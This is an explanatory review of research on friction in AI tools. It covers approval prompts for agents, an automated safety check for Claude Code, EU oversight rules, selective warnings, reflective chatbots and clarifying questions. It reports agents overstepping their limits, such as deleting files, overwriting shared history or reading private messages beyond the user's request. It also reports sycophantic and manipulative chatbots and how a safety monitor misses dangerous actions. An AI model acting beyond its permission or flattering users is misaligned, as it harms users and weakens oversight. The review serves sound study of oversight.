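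*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made the effect of the command clear. These numbers aren't enough to calculate how much turning off the prompts raises the risk, because the number of people who use each setting safely is unknown.

A product that asks users to confirm every action may be less safe than one that asks less often, if the prompts annoy users into approving everything in advance. Designers can reduce the need for prompts by confining the agent to a separate workspace, or by keeping earlier versions of files so that users can undo its changes. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only show that the user is tired. A user who has just approved twenty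 commands in a row is likely to accept an offer to turn off the prompts without thinking about it.

Letting people set rules in advance may not reduce prompts by much. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach. They may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them. However, Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

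### Automated checks instead of a person

An automated check doesn't get tired or annoyed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Actions that only read or search files skip it, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. For most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, a fast filter looks for anything suspicious. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again, reasoning through it before deciding.

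The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The software goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

The second look reduced friction by cutting the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The full system missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone.

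In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user knows what she meant by such a request. The paid testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lacked this knowledge, which is one of the main advantages a person has over an automated check.

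The programmer Simon Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This limit works even when neither the person nor the automated check notices a mistake.

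Users don't always stop doubtful actions when asked to approve them. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and asked the user about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. Users approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were harmless, since most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. But 36% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 43% let it read private messages.

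Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes work, and it advises users to review changes to important live systems themselves. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams. Anthropic's figures come from Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the check handles actions such as sending a personal email, or how carefully non-programmers would have reviewed such actions.

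### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and some medical devices. An ordinary programming agent usually falls outside this category.

Under the article, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt or stop the system. They should remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

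Article 14 doesn't require a confirmation prompt before every action. A prompt would let overseers stop the system, but would do little to keep them alert to automation bias if they approved nearly everything. A company that relied on prompts alone would struggle to show that its oversight was effective if its staff performed like Anthropic's testers.

As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those built into products that other EU safety laws already cover from August 2, 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

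## Placing warnings and extra steps only where an error is likely

Many of the steps described so far appear on every answer or action, and people pay less attention to an interruption the more often they see it. Selective friction is an extra click, a warning or a highlight that appears only on outputs that seem likely to be wrong or cause harm.

Adding friction to every turn burdens users even in short sessions. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with versions that added an obstacle to every turn. One version blurred each answer unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, and another rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words. All six obstacles increased workload and the time people took, though people felt the writing was more their own.

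To place warnings and extra steps selectively, a designer needs a signal that an answer may be wrong or that a mistake would have serious consequences. She also needs a threshold for how strong the signal must be before the software interrupts anyone.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If the software interrupts the user at every answer, only 5% of the interruptions are useful. Now suppose it interrupts only at answers it classifies as doubtful, and flags 80% of the wrong answers (40) and 10% of the right ones (95). The user gets 135 interruptions, about 30% of them useful, and 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are wrong.

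The flag changes which answers are worth checking. In the earlier flooring example, where a mistake cost $100, it would be worth spending up to 36 minutes checking a flagged answer but only 83 seconds on an unflagged one, so a three-minute check is worth doing only on flagged answers. If a mistake cost $1,000, the same check would be worth doing on every answer, so high stakes can justify an interruption even without a sign of an error.

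The benefit depends on how good the flag is and how often the AI is wrong:

| When the software interrupts | Interruptions | Useful | Wrong answers with no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, 5% wrong | 1,000 | 5% | 0 |
| Flag catches 80% of errors, 5% wrong | 135 | 30% | 10 of 865 |
| Flag catches 20% of errors, 5% wrong | 105 | 10% | 40 of 895 |
| Flag catches 80% of errors, 1% wrong | 107 | 7% | 2 of 893 |

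All three flags mistakenly mark 10% of right answers. As the last row shows, a flag that works well today may become a nuisance when a better model replaces the current one, because nearly all of its warnings will then be false alarms. Designers would have to reduce the false alarms as the AI improves.

Lowering the threshold for showing a warning catches more errors but also interrupts people more often when the AI is right. Tan and colleagues describe a study in which colored highlights on doubtful or contested passages acted as "speed bumps" for readers. Readers skimmed when there was too little friction, and too much burdened them unnecessarily.

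### An extra click before the AI's answer

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an extra click that appeared only on topics where a person seemed to know more than the AI. Their 100 American participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four topics. The first 20 were a quiz, and on the other 40, people could press a button to see the AI's answer.

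For 53 of the participants, pressing the button brought up a second one in any subject where they had beaten the AI's average score in the quiz. A message gave both scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the AI's prediction. The AI was a version of GPT-3.5, an old model, and the researchers deliberately made it worse at foreign policy and computer science.

| Subject | AI's accuracy | People who got the extra click | Accuracy without friction | Accuracy in the friction group |
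|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | about 90% | 0 of 53 | 67% | 67% |

People in the friction group looked at the AI's answers less often, and their accuracy didn't clearly change in any subject. Collins and colleagues find this encouraging because people did more of the work themselves without doing worse. But the result doesn't show that anyone got better at rejecting wrong answers, because the researchers recorded only final answers and couldn't tell when the AI had changed someone's mind. In mathematics, people without the extra click scored 67% with an AI that was right about 30% of the time. They must already have been avoiding or overruling most of its mistakes, which left little harm for the click to prevent.

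Designers who add friction in some subjects risk reducing use of the AI in others. Nobody got the extra click in biology, yet people in the friction group also looked at the AI's answers there less often. Biology was the one subject where they should have looked more, since copying every AI answer would have raised their score from 67% to about 90%. Their accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because people without friction weren't making good use of the AI's biology answers either.

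Collins and colleagues suggest that people who read about the AI's low scores in some subjects assumed it was weak in the others too, or that the message made them more confident in themselves. At the end, the friction group rated the AI lower than the other group did in all four subjects (55% against 60% in biology) and rated themselves higher (48% against 40%). Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but they all fit the researchers' explanation.

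It's also unclear how much the click itself mattered. The message told people that they were better than the AI at the subject. That is a good reason not to look at its answer, and some participants gave it. Testing one version with the click but no scores, and another with the scores but no click, would separate their effects.

The signal was also crude, because two right answers out of five were enough to beat the AI's average in mathematics. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least two right 37% of the time, and would then read that they were better at mathematics than the AI. The researchers acknowledge that five questions give only a rough estimate of what a person knows. They also warn that if expertise is unevenly spread across social groups, some groups will have to work harder than others to use the same AI.

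### Highlights and disclaimers

A highlight can show which part of an answer needs checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using an AI search tool. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The tool usually gave correct measurements, but in the last of three tasks, its first answer often gave the wrong cargo space.

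One group saw plain text, a second saw a red highlight on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw the red highlights plus green ones on the remaining measurements. In the last task, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on the first two tasks was high in every group, so the highlights didn't seem to make people reject good answers.

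The search logs show that the highlights had this effect because they led people to follow up more often when the answer was wrong. Among people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, those with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question 5 times out of 24 when the answer was right and 15 times out of 31 when it was wrong. Of the 19 people in the plain-text group who searched this way, only two followed up in either case. The highlights didn't significantly lower people's ratings of the tool's reliability.

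However, the researchers had arranged nearly ideal conditions, which few products can match. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so red highlights mostly marked real mistakes, and asking again usually produced the right figure.

Highlights helped much less in an experiment that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. In it, 400 people answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice with its less probable words in red or pink, others saw a sentence at the end of every answer reminding them to verify it, and others got the reasoning without the final answer.

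The table shows how often people answering the logic questions switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer. It also gives d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
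| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, so it mostly made people more cautious in general. The drop for right advice could be due to chance, but the bean-jar task showed a similar pattern. There, highlighting reduced how often people fully adopted good estimates from 47% to 30%, and bad ones from 32% to 23%. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

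Surprisingly, only the disclaimer, which wasn't selective, clearly improved discrimination on the logic questions. It is unclear how much weight to give this result, because the researchers ran dozens of comparisons, it was only just statistically significant, and the disclaimer didn't clearly help with the bean jars. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues expect that people would stop noticing a fixed disclaimer after longer use, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely.

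The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. When a car's cargo space is highlighted in red, the user can look up that number in seconds. Participants who saw a pink word in a logical argument had nothing to look up, and they couldn't ask GPT-4o a follow-up question. The researchers had also prepared the wrong advice on purpose, so the model's uncertainty about individual words may have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

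A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much the AI influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

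Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. Neither clearly changed how willing people were to apologize or make amends, or how right they thought they were, though the data don't rule out a small effect on the latter. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side, so the warnings were accurate in every conversation, and false alarms can't explain why they had so little effect. The researchers suggest that people may have doubted that the warnings applied to them, or that the chatbot may have influenced people by making them feel understood, which the warnings didn't change.

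### Why a confidence score may not improve decisions

Some designs show a confidence score on every answer instead of a flag. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which such scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

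Suppose an AI gives ten answers, each with an accurate confidence score of 70%, so about three are wrong. A user who understands the score still doesn't know which three. If she would be right only half the time on her own and has no way to check, she should accept all ten, which she might have done anyway. The score helps her only if it is lower than her own chance of being right, or if it prompts her to check an answer she would otherwise have accepted.

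A confidence score can be accurate on average without helping the user decide what to check. An AI that is right 95% of the time could attach "95% confident" to every answer, and the user would have no reason to check one answer before another. Selective friction needs scores that differ between right and wrong answers.

### Do people trust unmarked answers too much?

The main objection to selective friction is that if some answers carry a warning, people may assume the others are fine. The best evidence for this comes from warnings on news headlines.

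These warnings work on the items that carry them. A meta-analysis of 21 studies with 14,133 adults, reported in The Psychologist, found that fact-checkers' labels helped even among people who distrust fact-checkers. *Fact-checking works* (2024), published by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, reports that they reduce belief in false content by an average of 27.6% and the intention to share it by 24.7%.

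Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied how tagging some headlines as disputed affects belief in the rest. They asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These participants believed the tagged headlines less than a control group did, but they believed the untagged ones more, including the six false ones.

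According to 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a summary of the study, belief in untagged headlines rose by almost a third as much as belief in tagged ones fell. If that increase stayed the same however few headlines were tagged, fact-checkers would have to tag about a quarter of all false headlines to keep overall belief in them from rising. The increase would probably shrink when tags are rare, because people would have less reason to think that anyone had checked the untagged headlines.

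Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that this reaction can be reasonable. Someone who sees no tag can't tell whether fact-checkers approved the headline or never looked at it. As long as they might have looked, the missing tag is weak evidence that the headline is true.

With AI answers, a missing flag can be much stronger evidence that an answer is correct, because software can examine every answer. In the example of 1,000 answers, the chance of an error falls from 5% overall to 1.2% among answers without a flag. People should trust those answers more, but only as much as the flag's accuracy justifies.

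Suppose users miss 40 of the 50 wrong answers when there are no flags. With flags, they catch 60% of the flagged errors but stop checking everything else. If the flags mark 80% of the errors, users miss 26. If the flags mark only 20%, users miss 44, more than they missed without flags. Flags that miss most errors can therefore do harm even when they work as designed, if users don't know how many errors go unflagged.

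The problem is worse when a label describes something other than accuracy. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people news posts with pictures, some of which were labeled as AI-generated. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated pictures. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled, human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled ones. People had used a label about the picture's origin to judge whether the claim was true.

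Sometimes unmarked items lose trust instead. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites research in which misinformation labels also lowered trust in unrelated information, and people in Collins and colleagues' experiment avoided the AI even in biology. Whether this happens may depend on what people think the warning is about. If a tag seems to come from checking individual headlines, people may assume the untagged ones passed the check. If a message says the AI gets only three questions in ten right, people may apply it to everything the AI produces. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

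One remedy is to mark the good answers too. In a second study with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues asked which headlines people would consider sharing. Adding "TRUE" tags to some of the headlines fact-checkers had verified removed the extra trust in untagged ones, and slightly reversed it. Far fewer people then thought an untagged headline had passed a check.

The green highlights in the car experiment, which resemble a "verified" mark, meant only that the model had assigned a measurement a high probability, so a wrong figure could have been green. An AI product would need to reserve its "verified" mark for answers that had been checked against a reliable source, and make clear that the rest had not been.

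*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights doubtful reasoning on web pages. The paper considers letting people read the text without highlights first, so that they have to judge all of it themselves, but people may resist correction once they have formed an opinion. The tool also shows users how accurate its detection is, which could help them decide how far to trust passages it hasn't highlighted.

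### Where the signal comes from

Many flags are based on the AI's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and designers can highlight the places where the chosen one had a low probability. But that number measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the statement is true. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big" while describing something correctly, or repeat a common misconception with a probability close to 100%. The second case is more dangerous because many users would make the same mistake, and no flag warns them.

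Designers can't always get these probabilities, either. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 in their highlighting experiment because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for the newer GPT-3.5.

One approach is to ask the model how sure it is, but Ibrahim and colleagues write in their earlier paper on overreliance that current models can't reliably express uncertainty, whether in words or as a score. Training may be part of the cause, since the people who rate models' answers often prefer ones that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and flag the answer if it varies. This should catch guesses, but it will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

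A separate check can avoid some of these weaknesses. Claude Code's automated check rarely blocks harmless commands. At the rates reported earlier, about half of its blocks would be justified even if only one command in 200 were dangerous. If it blocked 10% of harmless commands, as the flag in the made-up example did, only about 4% of its blocks would be justified. When errors are rare, avoiding false alarms does more to keep interruptions useful than catching the last few errors.

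The user's behavior can also signal that an error is likely. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) compares how people worked with a model's answers that contained planted misinformation. Those who adopted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the answer. Those who adopted a lot kept going back to the model's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but eventually accepted the misinformation.

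Software could interrupt only people who don't seem to be checking, for example when someone pastes in a whole answer seconds after it appears. It would miss people who hesitate but then accept the answer anyway. It would also interrupt people over many correct answers, because careless copying doesn't make an answer more likely to be wrong. Interrupting only when the answer is doubtful and the user seems careless would reduce interruptions further, but it would also miss more errors.

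## Questions, doubts and refusals from the AI itself

Friction can also come from what the AI writes. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a letter turning down a job applicant. The chatbot could write it immediately, or first ask which job the letter is about. It could also ask why she is rejecting this person, argue that she shouldn't, say it isn't sure what local employment law requires, or give her an outline and leave the writing to her.

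Asking which job it was lets the AI write a better letter, so the manager has fewer mistakes to catch. The other responses are meant to improve the manager's own judgment, which is harder.

### An AI that asks instead of answering

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares an AI that gives advice with one that prompts reflection. The team, a British consultancy that applies behavioral research to policy, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four decisions on which people tend to show a known bias. One group had no AI. Another could click to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send that chatbot at least one message before answering. The last group also had to send a message, but their chatbot was instructed to give no answers and to ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

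Each decision came in two versions, which BIT assigned at random:

- **Sunk cost:** People had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and had paid either the full $300 or a $30 deposit. A library then offered a better room for free.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver had taken the route that was less often late, and the passenger had either caught or missed a flight. People chose a route for the next trip.
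- **Anchoring:** People said whether the number of daily births in the US was above or below 100, or above or below 50,000. They then estimated it.
- **Decoy effect:** People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online one for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is plainly worse than getting both for the same price.

A larger gap between the answers to the two versions means a larger bias. The table gives the gap in percentage points, except for anchoring, where it gives the gap between median estimates.

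| Bias | No AI | Optional advice | Required advice | Required reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required advice reduced the first three biases but tripled the decoy effect, the gap between how often people chose the $125 bundle with and without the print-only decoy. When BIT tried out the chatbot, it found two mistakes that may have widened this gap. When the decoy was present, the chatbot correctly explained that it was there to push people toward the bundle, but then recommended the bundle as the logical choice. When there was no decoy, the chatbot could mistake the bundle for a trick to make the online subscription look cheap, and steer people away from it.

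The reflective chatbot didn't clearly reduce any of the four biases, but it did much less harm than direct advice on the magazine question. We would expect both results if it had less influence on people, so that they missed out on good advice but also avoided bad advice. The results don't suggest that reflection made people better at telling good advice from bad.

Some of the tests are imperfect. On the births question, the chatbot could tell people the answer (about 9,900), so they could get it right without reasoning any differently. On the hotel question, people who had paid only the deposit would owe another $270 if they kept the room, so they had a better reason to leave than those who had paid in full. The library was still the better choice for both groups. Among people who had paid in full, about 52% kept the room without AI, 32% with required advice, and 53% with the reflective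 chatbot.

Many people also quit the experiment. Completion rates were 94% without AI, 83% with optional advice, 70% with required advice and 65% with the reflective chatbot. People who quit differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this difference could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the results.

BIT then gave everyone two similar problems to solve without the AI, about gym classes and a cinema ticket. Neither kind of chatbot had clearly changed how people handled them. If the questions had taught people to notice a sunk cost, the lesson didn't carry over to another problem a few minutes later.

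### Questions and critiques about a specific flaw

BIT's reflective chatbot used stock questions that would suit almost any problem. A question may work better if it directs people to a particular weakness. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid.

People were significantly better at spotting flawed statements when the AI's feedback was phrased as a question than when they got an ordinary explanation or no feedback. For example, a statement might claim that a mayor caused a rise in crime because crime rose after she took office. An ordinary explanation would be that one event following another doesn't prove cause. The question version might be, "If crime rises after someone takes office, does it follow that she caused it?"

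But the AI in that experiment was always right, so the result doesn't show that questions help people catch an AI's mistakes. A question based on a wrong diagnosis would direct people to a flaw that isn't there.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) attached short critiques, which they called "provocations", to an AI's own suggestions. The 24 participants used an AI tool to shortlist either charity grants or films for a family movie night. The tool suggested criteria for ranking the options, such as grant size. Half the participants also saw a provocation beside each suggestion, for example that a larger grant might not do more good.

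In interviews and while thinking aloud, participants said the provocations prompted them to question the AI's suggestions and consider alternatives, but the quantitative results don't confirm this. Participants who saw provocations took 155 actions in the tool, and those who didn't took 152. The shortlists made with provocations were more varied, which would be a good sign if the AI tends to make everyone's work alike. But that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences in overall scores for reflection and trust.

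People who saw provocations also agreed less strongly that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1). They may have assumed that the tool was already doing the criticizing. But this was one of 30 questions about reflection, and one or two would probably differ by chance. With 12 people in each group, the study is too small to show whether provocations help.

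Counterarguments can also persuade people without making them more accurate. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that an AI's counterarguments could reverse people's judgments in moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. People changed their minds more often when they were unsure or found the dilemma hard, so those who most need help thinking may be the easiest to sway.

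BIT's reflective chatbot narrowed the gap between people's approval of two ways of killing one person to save five. Without AI, the share who approved of diverting a runaway train was 71 percentage points higher than the share who approved of pushing a man in front of it. With the chatbot, the gap was about 56 points. BIT suggests that the chatbot's questions made people consider how similar the cases are, but notes that some moral philosophies treat them differently, so greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgment.

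### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI can express doubt in the answer itself, rather than through the highlights and labels described earlier. Welzel and Vincent cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, warns that people may trust an AI more, rather than less, when it seems careful and adds caveats, even if it is wrong. A person who hears an advisor admit uncertainty on one point may assume the advisor is sure of everything else.

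The fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also tested explanations that described the AI's uncertainty, which the researchers expected to help people decide when to agree with the AI. These explanations didn't show the expected advantage over ordinary ones. People rated them as more helpful than no explanation, but disagreed about how useful they were.

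An AI can go further and leave out its conclusion. When Bo and colleagues tested this with logic questions, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers the same experiment, reports that people in some conditions became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly rejecting its advice. Working out the last step themselves could make people surer of a conclusion the AI had led them to.

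### Clarifying questions and pauses

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, use the term "positive friction" for moves that slow a conversation down but improve its outcome. They tested three such moves: asking a question, stating an assumption, and giving more detail than the user asked for. One test involved booking services such as hotels and restaurants, and in the other an AI carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation.

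| What the AI did | Bookings that met every request | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added friction | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Stated assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Asked questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Gave extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

In the household tasks, asking questions also cut the average number of physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1, presumably because the AI spent less time searching for things. The AI did worse when it used all three moves together than when it used none. İnan and colleagues think it used up its limited number of steps talking.

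In these tests, a second AI model played the user, and it never got bored, took offense or misunderstood a question. The tests also measured whether the AI did the task properly, not whether anyone became better at judging its work.

The researchers looked for pauses such as "Let me think" in existing conversations between people. Pauses tended to occur in longer exchanges, though that pattern could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether pauses improve success.

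Whether the AI should ask a clarifying question depends on how likely it is to guess wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. If there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood, and a misunderstanding would waste ten minutes, a question that settles the matter saves two minutes on average, which easily justifies the 20 seconds it might take to answer. If the chance is only 2%, the question saves 12 seconds on average and isn't worth asking. As with checking, better models should need to ask less often.

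### A second AI that watches the first

A separate AI could also raise the doubts. A company whose chatbot steers customers toward certain products has little reason to make it warn them about the steering, but an independent monitor has no such conflict of interest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a cartoon watchdog partly for this reason. As described earlier, warnings that could be dismissed made people less likely to follow the chatbot's steering, while warnings that required a written reply didn't clearly help.

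The experiment also included two groups who were warned before starting. One read a description of five manipulative tactics, and the other also wrote an example of one. These groups followed the chatbot's steering about 60% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from the 72% among people with no help.

People could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten manipulative messages the researchers had planned. The warnings didn't lead people to flag more messages or to see the chatbot as more manipulative afterwards. Flattery was especially hard to notice. People flagged it 4% of the time and went along with it 77% of the time. The dismissible warnings therefore seem to have changed people's choices without teaching them to recognize manipulation, so the benefit might disappear once the warnings stop.

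False alarms were common. People in the dismissible group saw about 13 warnings each, about four of them at points where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation. The share of false alarms would be much higher in a real product, where most conversations probably involve no manipulation.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, allows some dependence if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, Claude should just write it, but someone who wants to learn needs different help. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, but needless caveats and unrequested lectures also count as failures. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a person, though a pause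 is most likely to be justified just before a potentially destructive action.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the possible harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. Often the model should make a reasonable guess, say what it assumed and invite a correction, which takes less of the user's time than a question. When it is unsure whether a side effect of an action is acceptable, it should check with the user.

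Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is mostly about control. THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Microsoft's separate design guidance is closer to the research described here. Its *AI-framed questioning* cites Danry and colleagues' experiment and recommends placing questions beside an AI's output. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

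These documents describe what the companies want, and training may work against it. İnan and colleagues cite research in which people comparing answers for training usually rejected those that expressed uncertainty. BIT proposes telling such raters to reward "helpful friction", such as encouraging users to reexamine their assumptions. Given BIT's own results, raters would first need evidence of which kinds of friction help.

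### Do smooth answers displace thinking?

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, make a strong case for friction. They argue that people mistake fluent writing for accuracy and stop looking for problems once a neat explanation satisfies their wish for a definite answer. Beginners lose the most, because they never build the knowledge they need to judge later answers. The researchers propose having several AI models disagree openly, with one playing devil's advocate, so that the user has to decide between them. They accept that effortless answers are fine for simple, low-stakes lookups.

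Xu and colleagues draw their main data from a classification of 1,223 research papers, which found that about two-thirds of recent work favored effortless design. That finding describes researchers' priorities, but it doesn't measure how smooth answers affect people, and the paper reports no experiment with users.

Other evidence supports part of the argument. Shaw and Nave's participants often adopted wrong answers that came with a short justification. In a trial by Bastani et al., students who practiced with ordinary GPT-4 did worse on a later exam than students who practiced without AI. Students who used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of full solutions did much better in practice than those without AI, and about as well on the exam. Withholding the answer seems to have prevented most of the harm, although the tutor also made fewer mistakes because the researchers had given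 it the correct solutions.

That result concerns learning, but withholding answers can make the immediate work worse. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate students wrote mathematics problems and revised them with help from GPT-4o, which either asked two guiding questions or offered two rewritten versions. The problems improved more with the rewritten versions, mainly in clarity and novelty, and revising took longer with the questions. Students could copy from the rewritten versions, so some of the extra quality was the AI's own. The researchers didn't test what the students learned.

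The proposal to force a choice between disagreeing models is less well supported. Experiments by BIT and by Drosos and colleagues suggest that prompting people to think doesn't reliably make them think better. When two models disagree, the user at least learns that one of them is wrong, but she still has to work out which.

### Is it paternalistic?

Critics object that an AI should give people the answers they ask for, and should not decide that they ought to think harder. BIT raises a related worry about using AI to improve people's decisions, asking who sets the goals and how users could tell that the AI was influencing them.

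Some people want AI to question them. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people helping to design a learning tool asked for hints first and full solutions only after they had tried a problem. One complained of "unnecessary friction", but he meant questions he couldn't reply to. But these people were thinking about how to learn, and they might want something else when they are trying to finish a report.

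People's preferences can also conflict with what they think is good for them. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared an AI that questioned instructors about their teaching with one that gave long, direct answers. Only 39% of the instructors preferred the version they thought had taught them more. This suggests that giving people what they like does not always serve them best, though their belief that they learned something is only weak evidence that they did.

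The objection is strongest when the user didn't ask for the questions and can't turn them off. It is much weaker for a clarifying question, which serves the user's own goal, or for a tutoring mode the user chose.

Critics also say that questions waste experts' time. The instructors typically sent 10 messages to the AI that asked questions and 4 to the one that answered directly. If each message takes half a minute, that is three extra minutes per conversation. An expert may gain less from the questions, since she probably already knows the usual objections. Drosos and colleagues found that expertise, urgency and the importance of the task affected how people experienced the critiques. But only 12 people saw the critiques, too few to show whether experts benefit less than beginners.

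Questions don't always make a conversation longer. In İnan and colleagues' simulated bookings, conversations took just under five turns whether or not the AI asked clarifying questions, probably because asking left it with fewer misunderstandings to correct.

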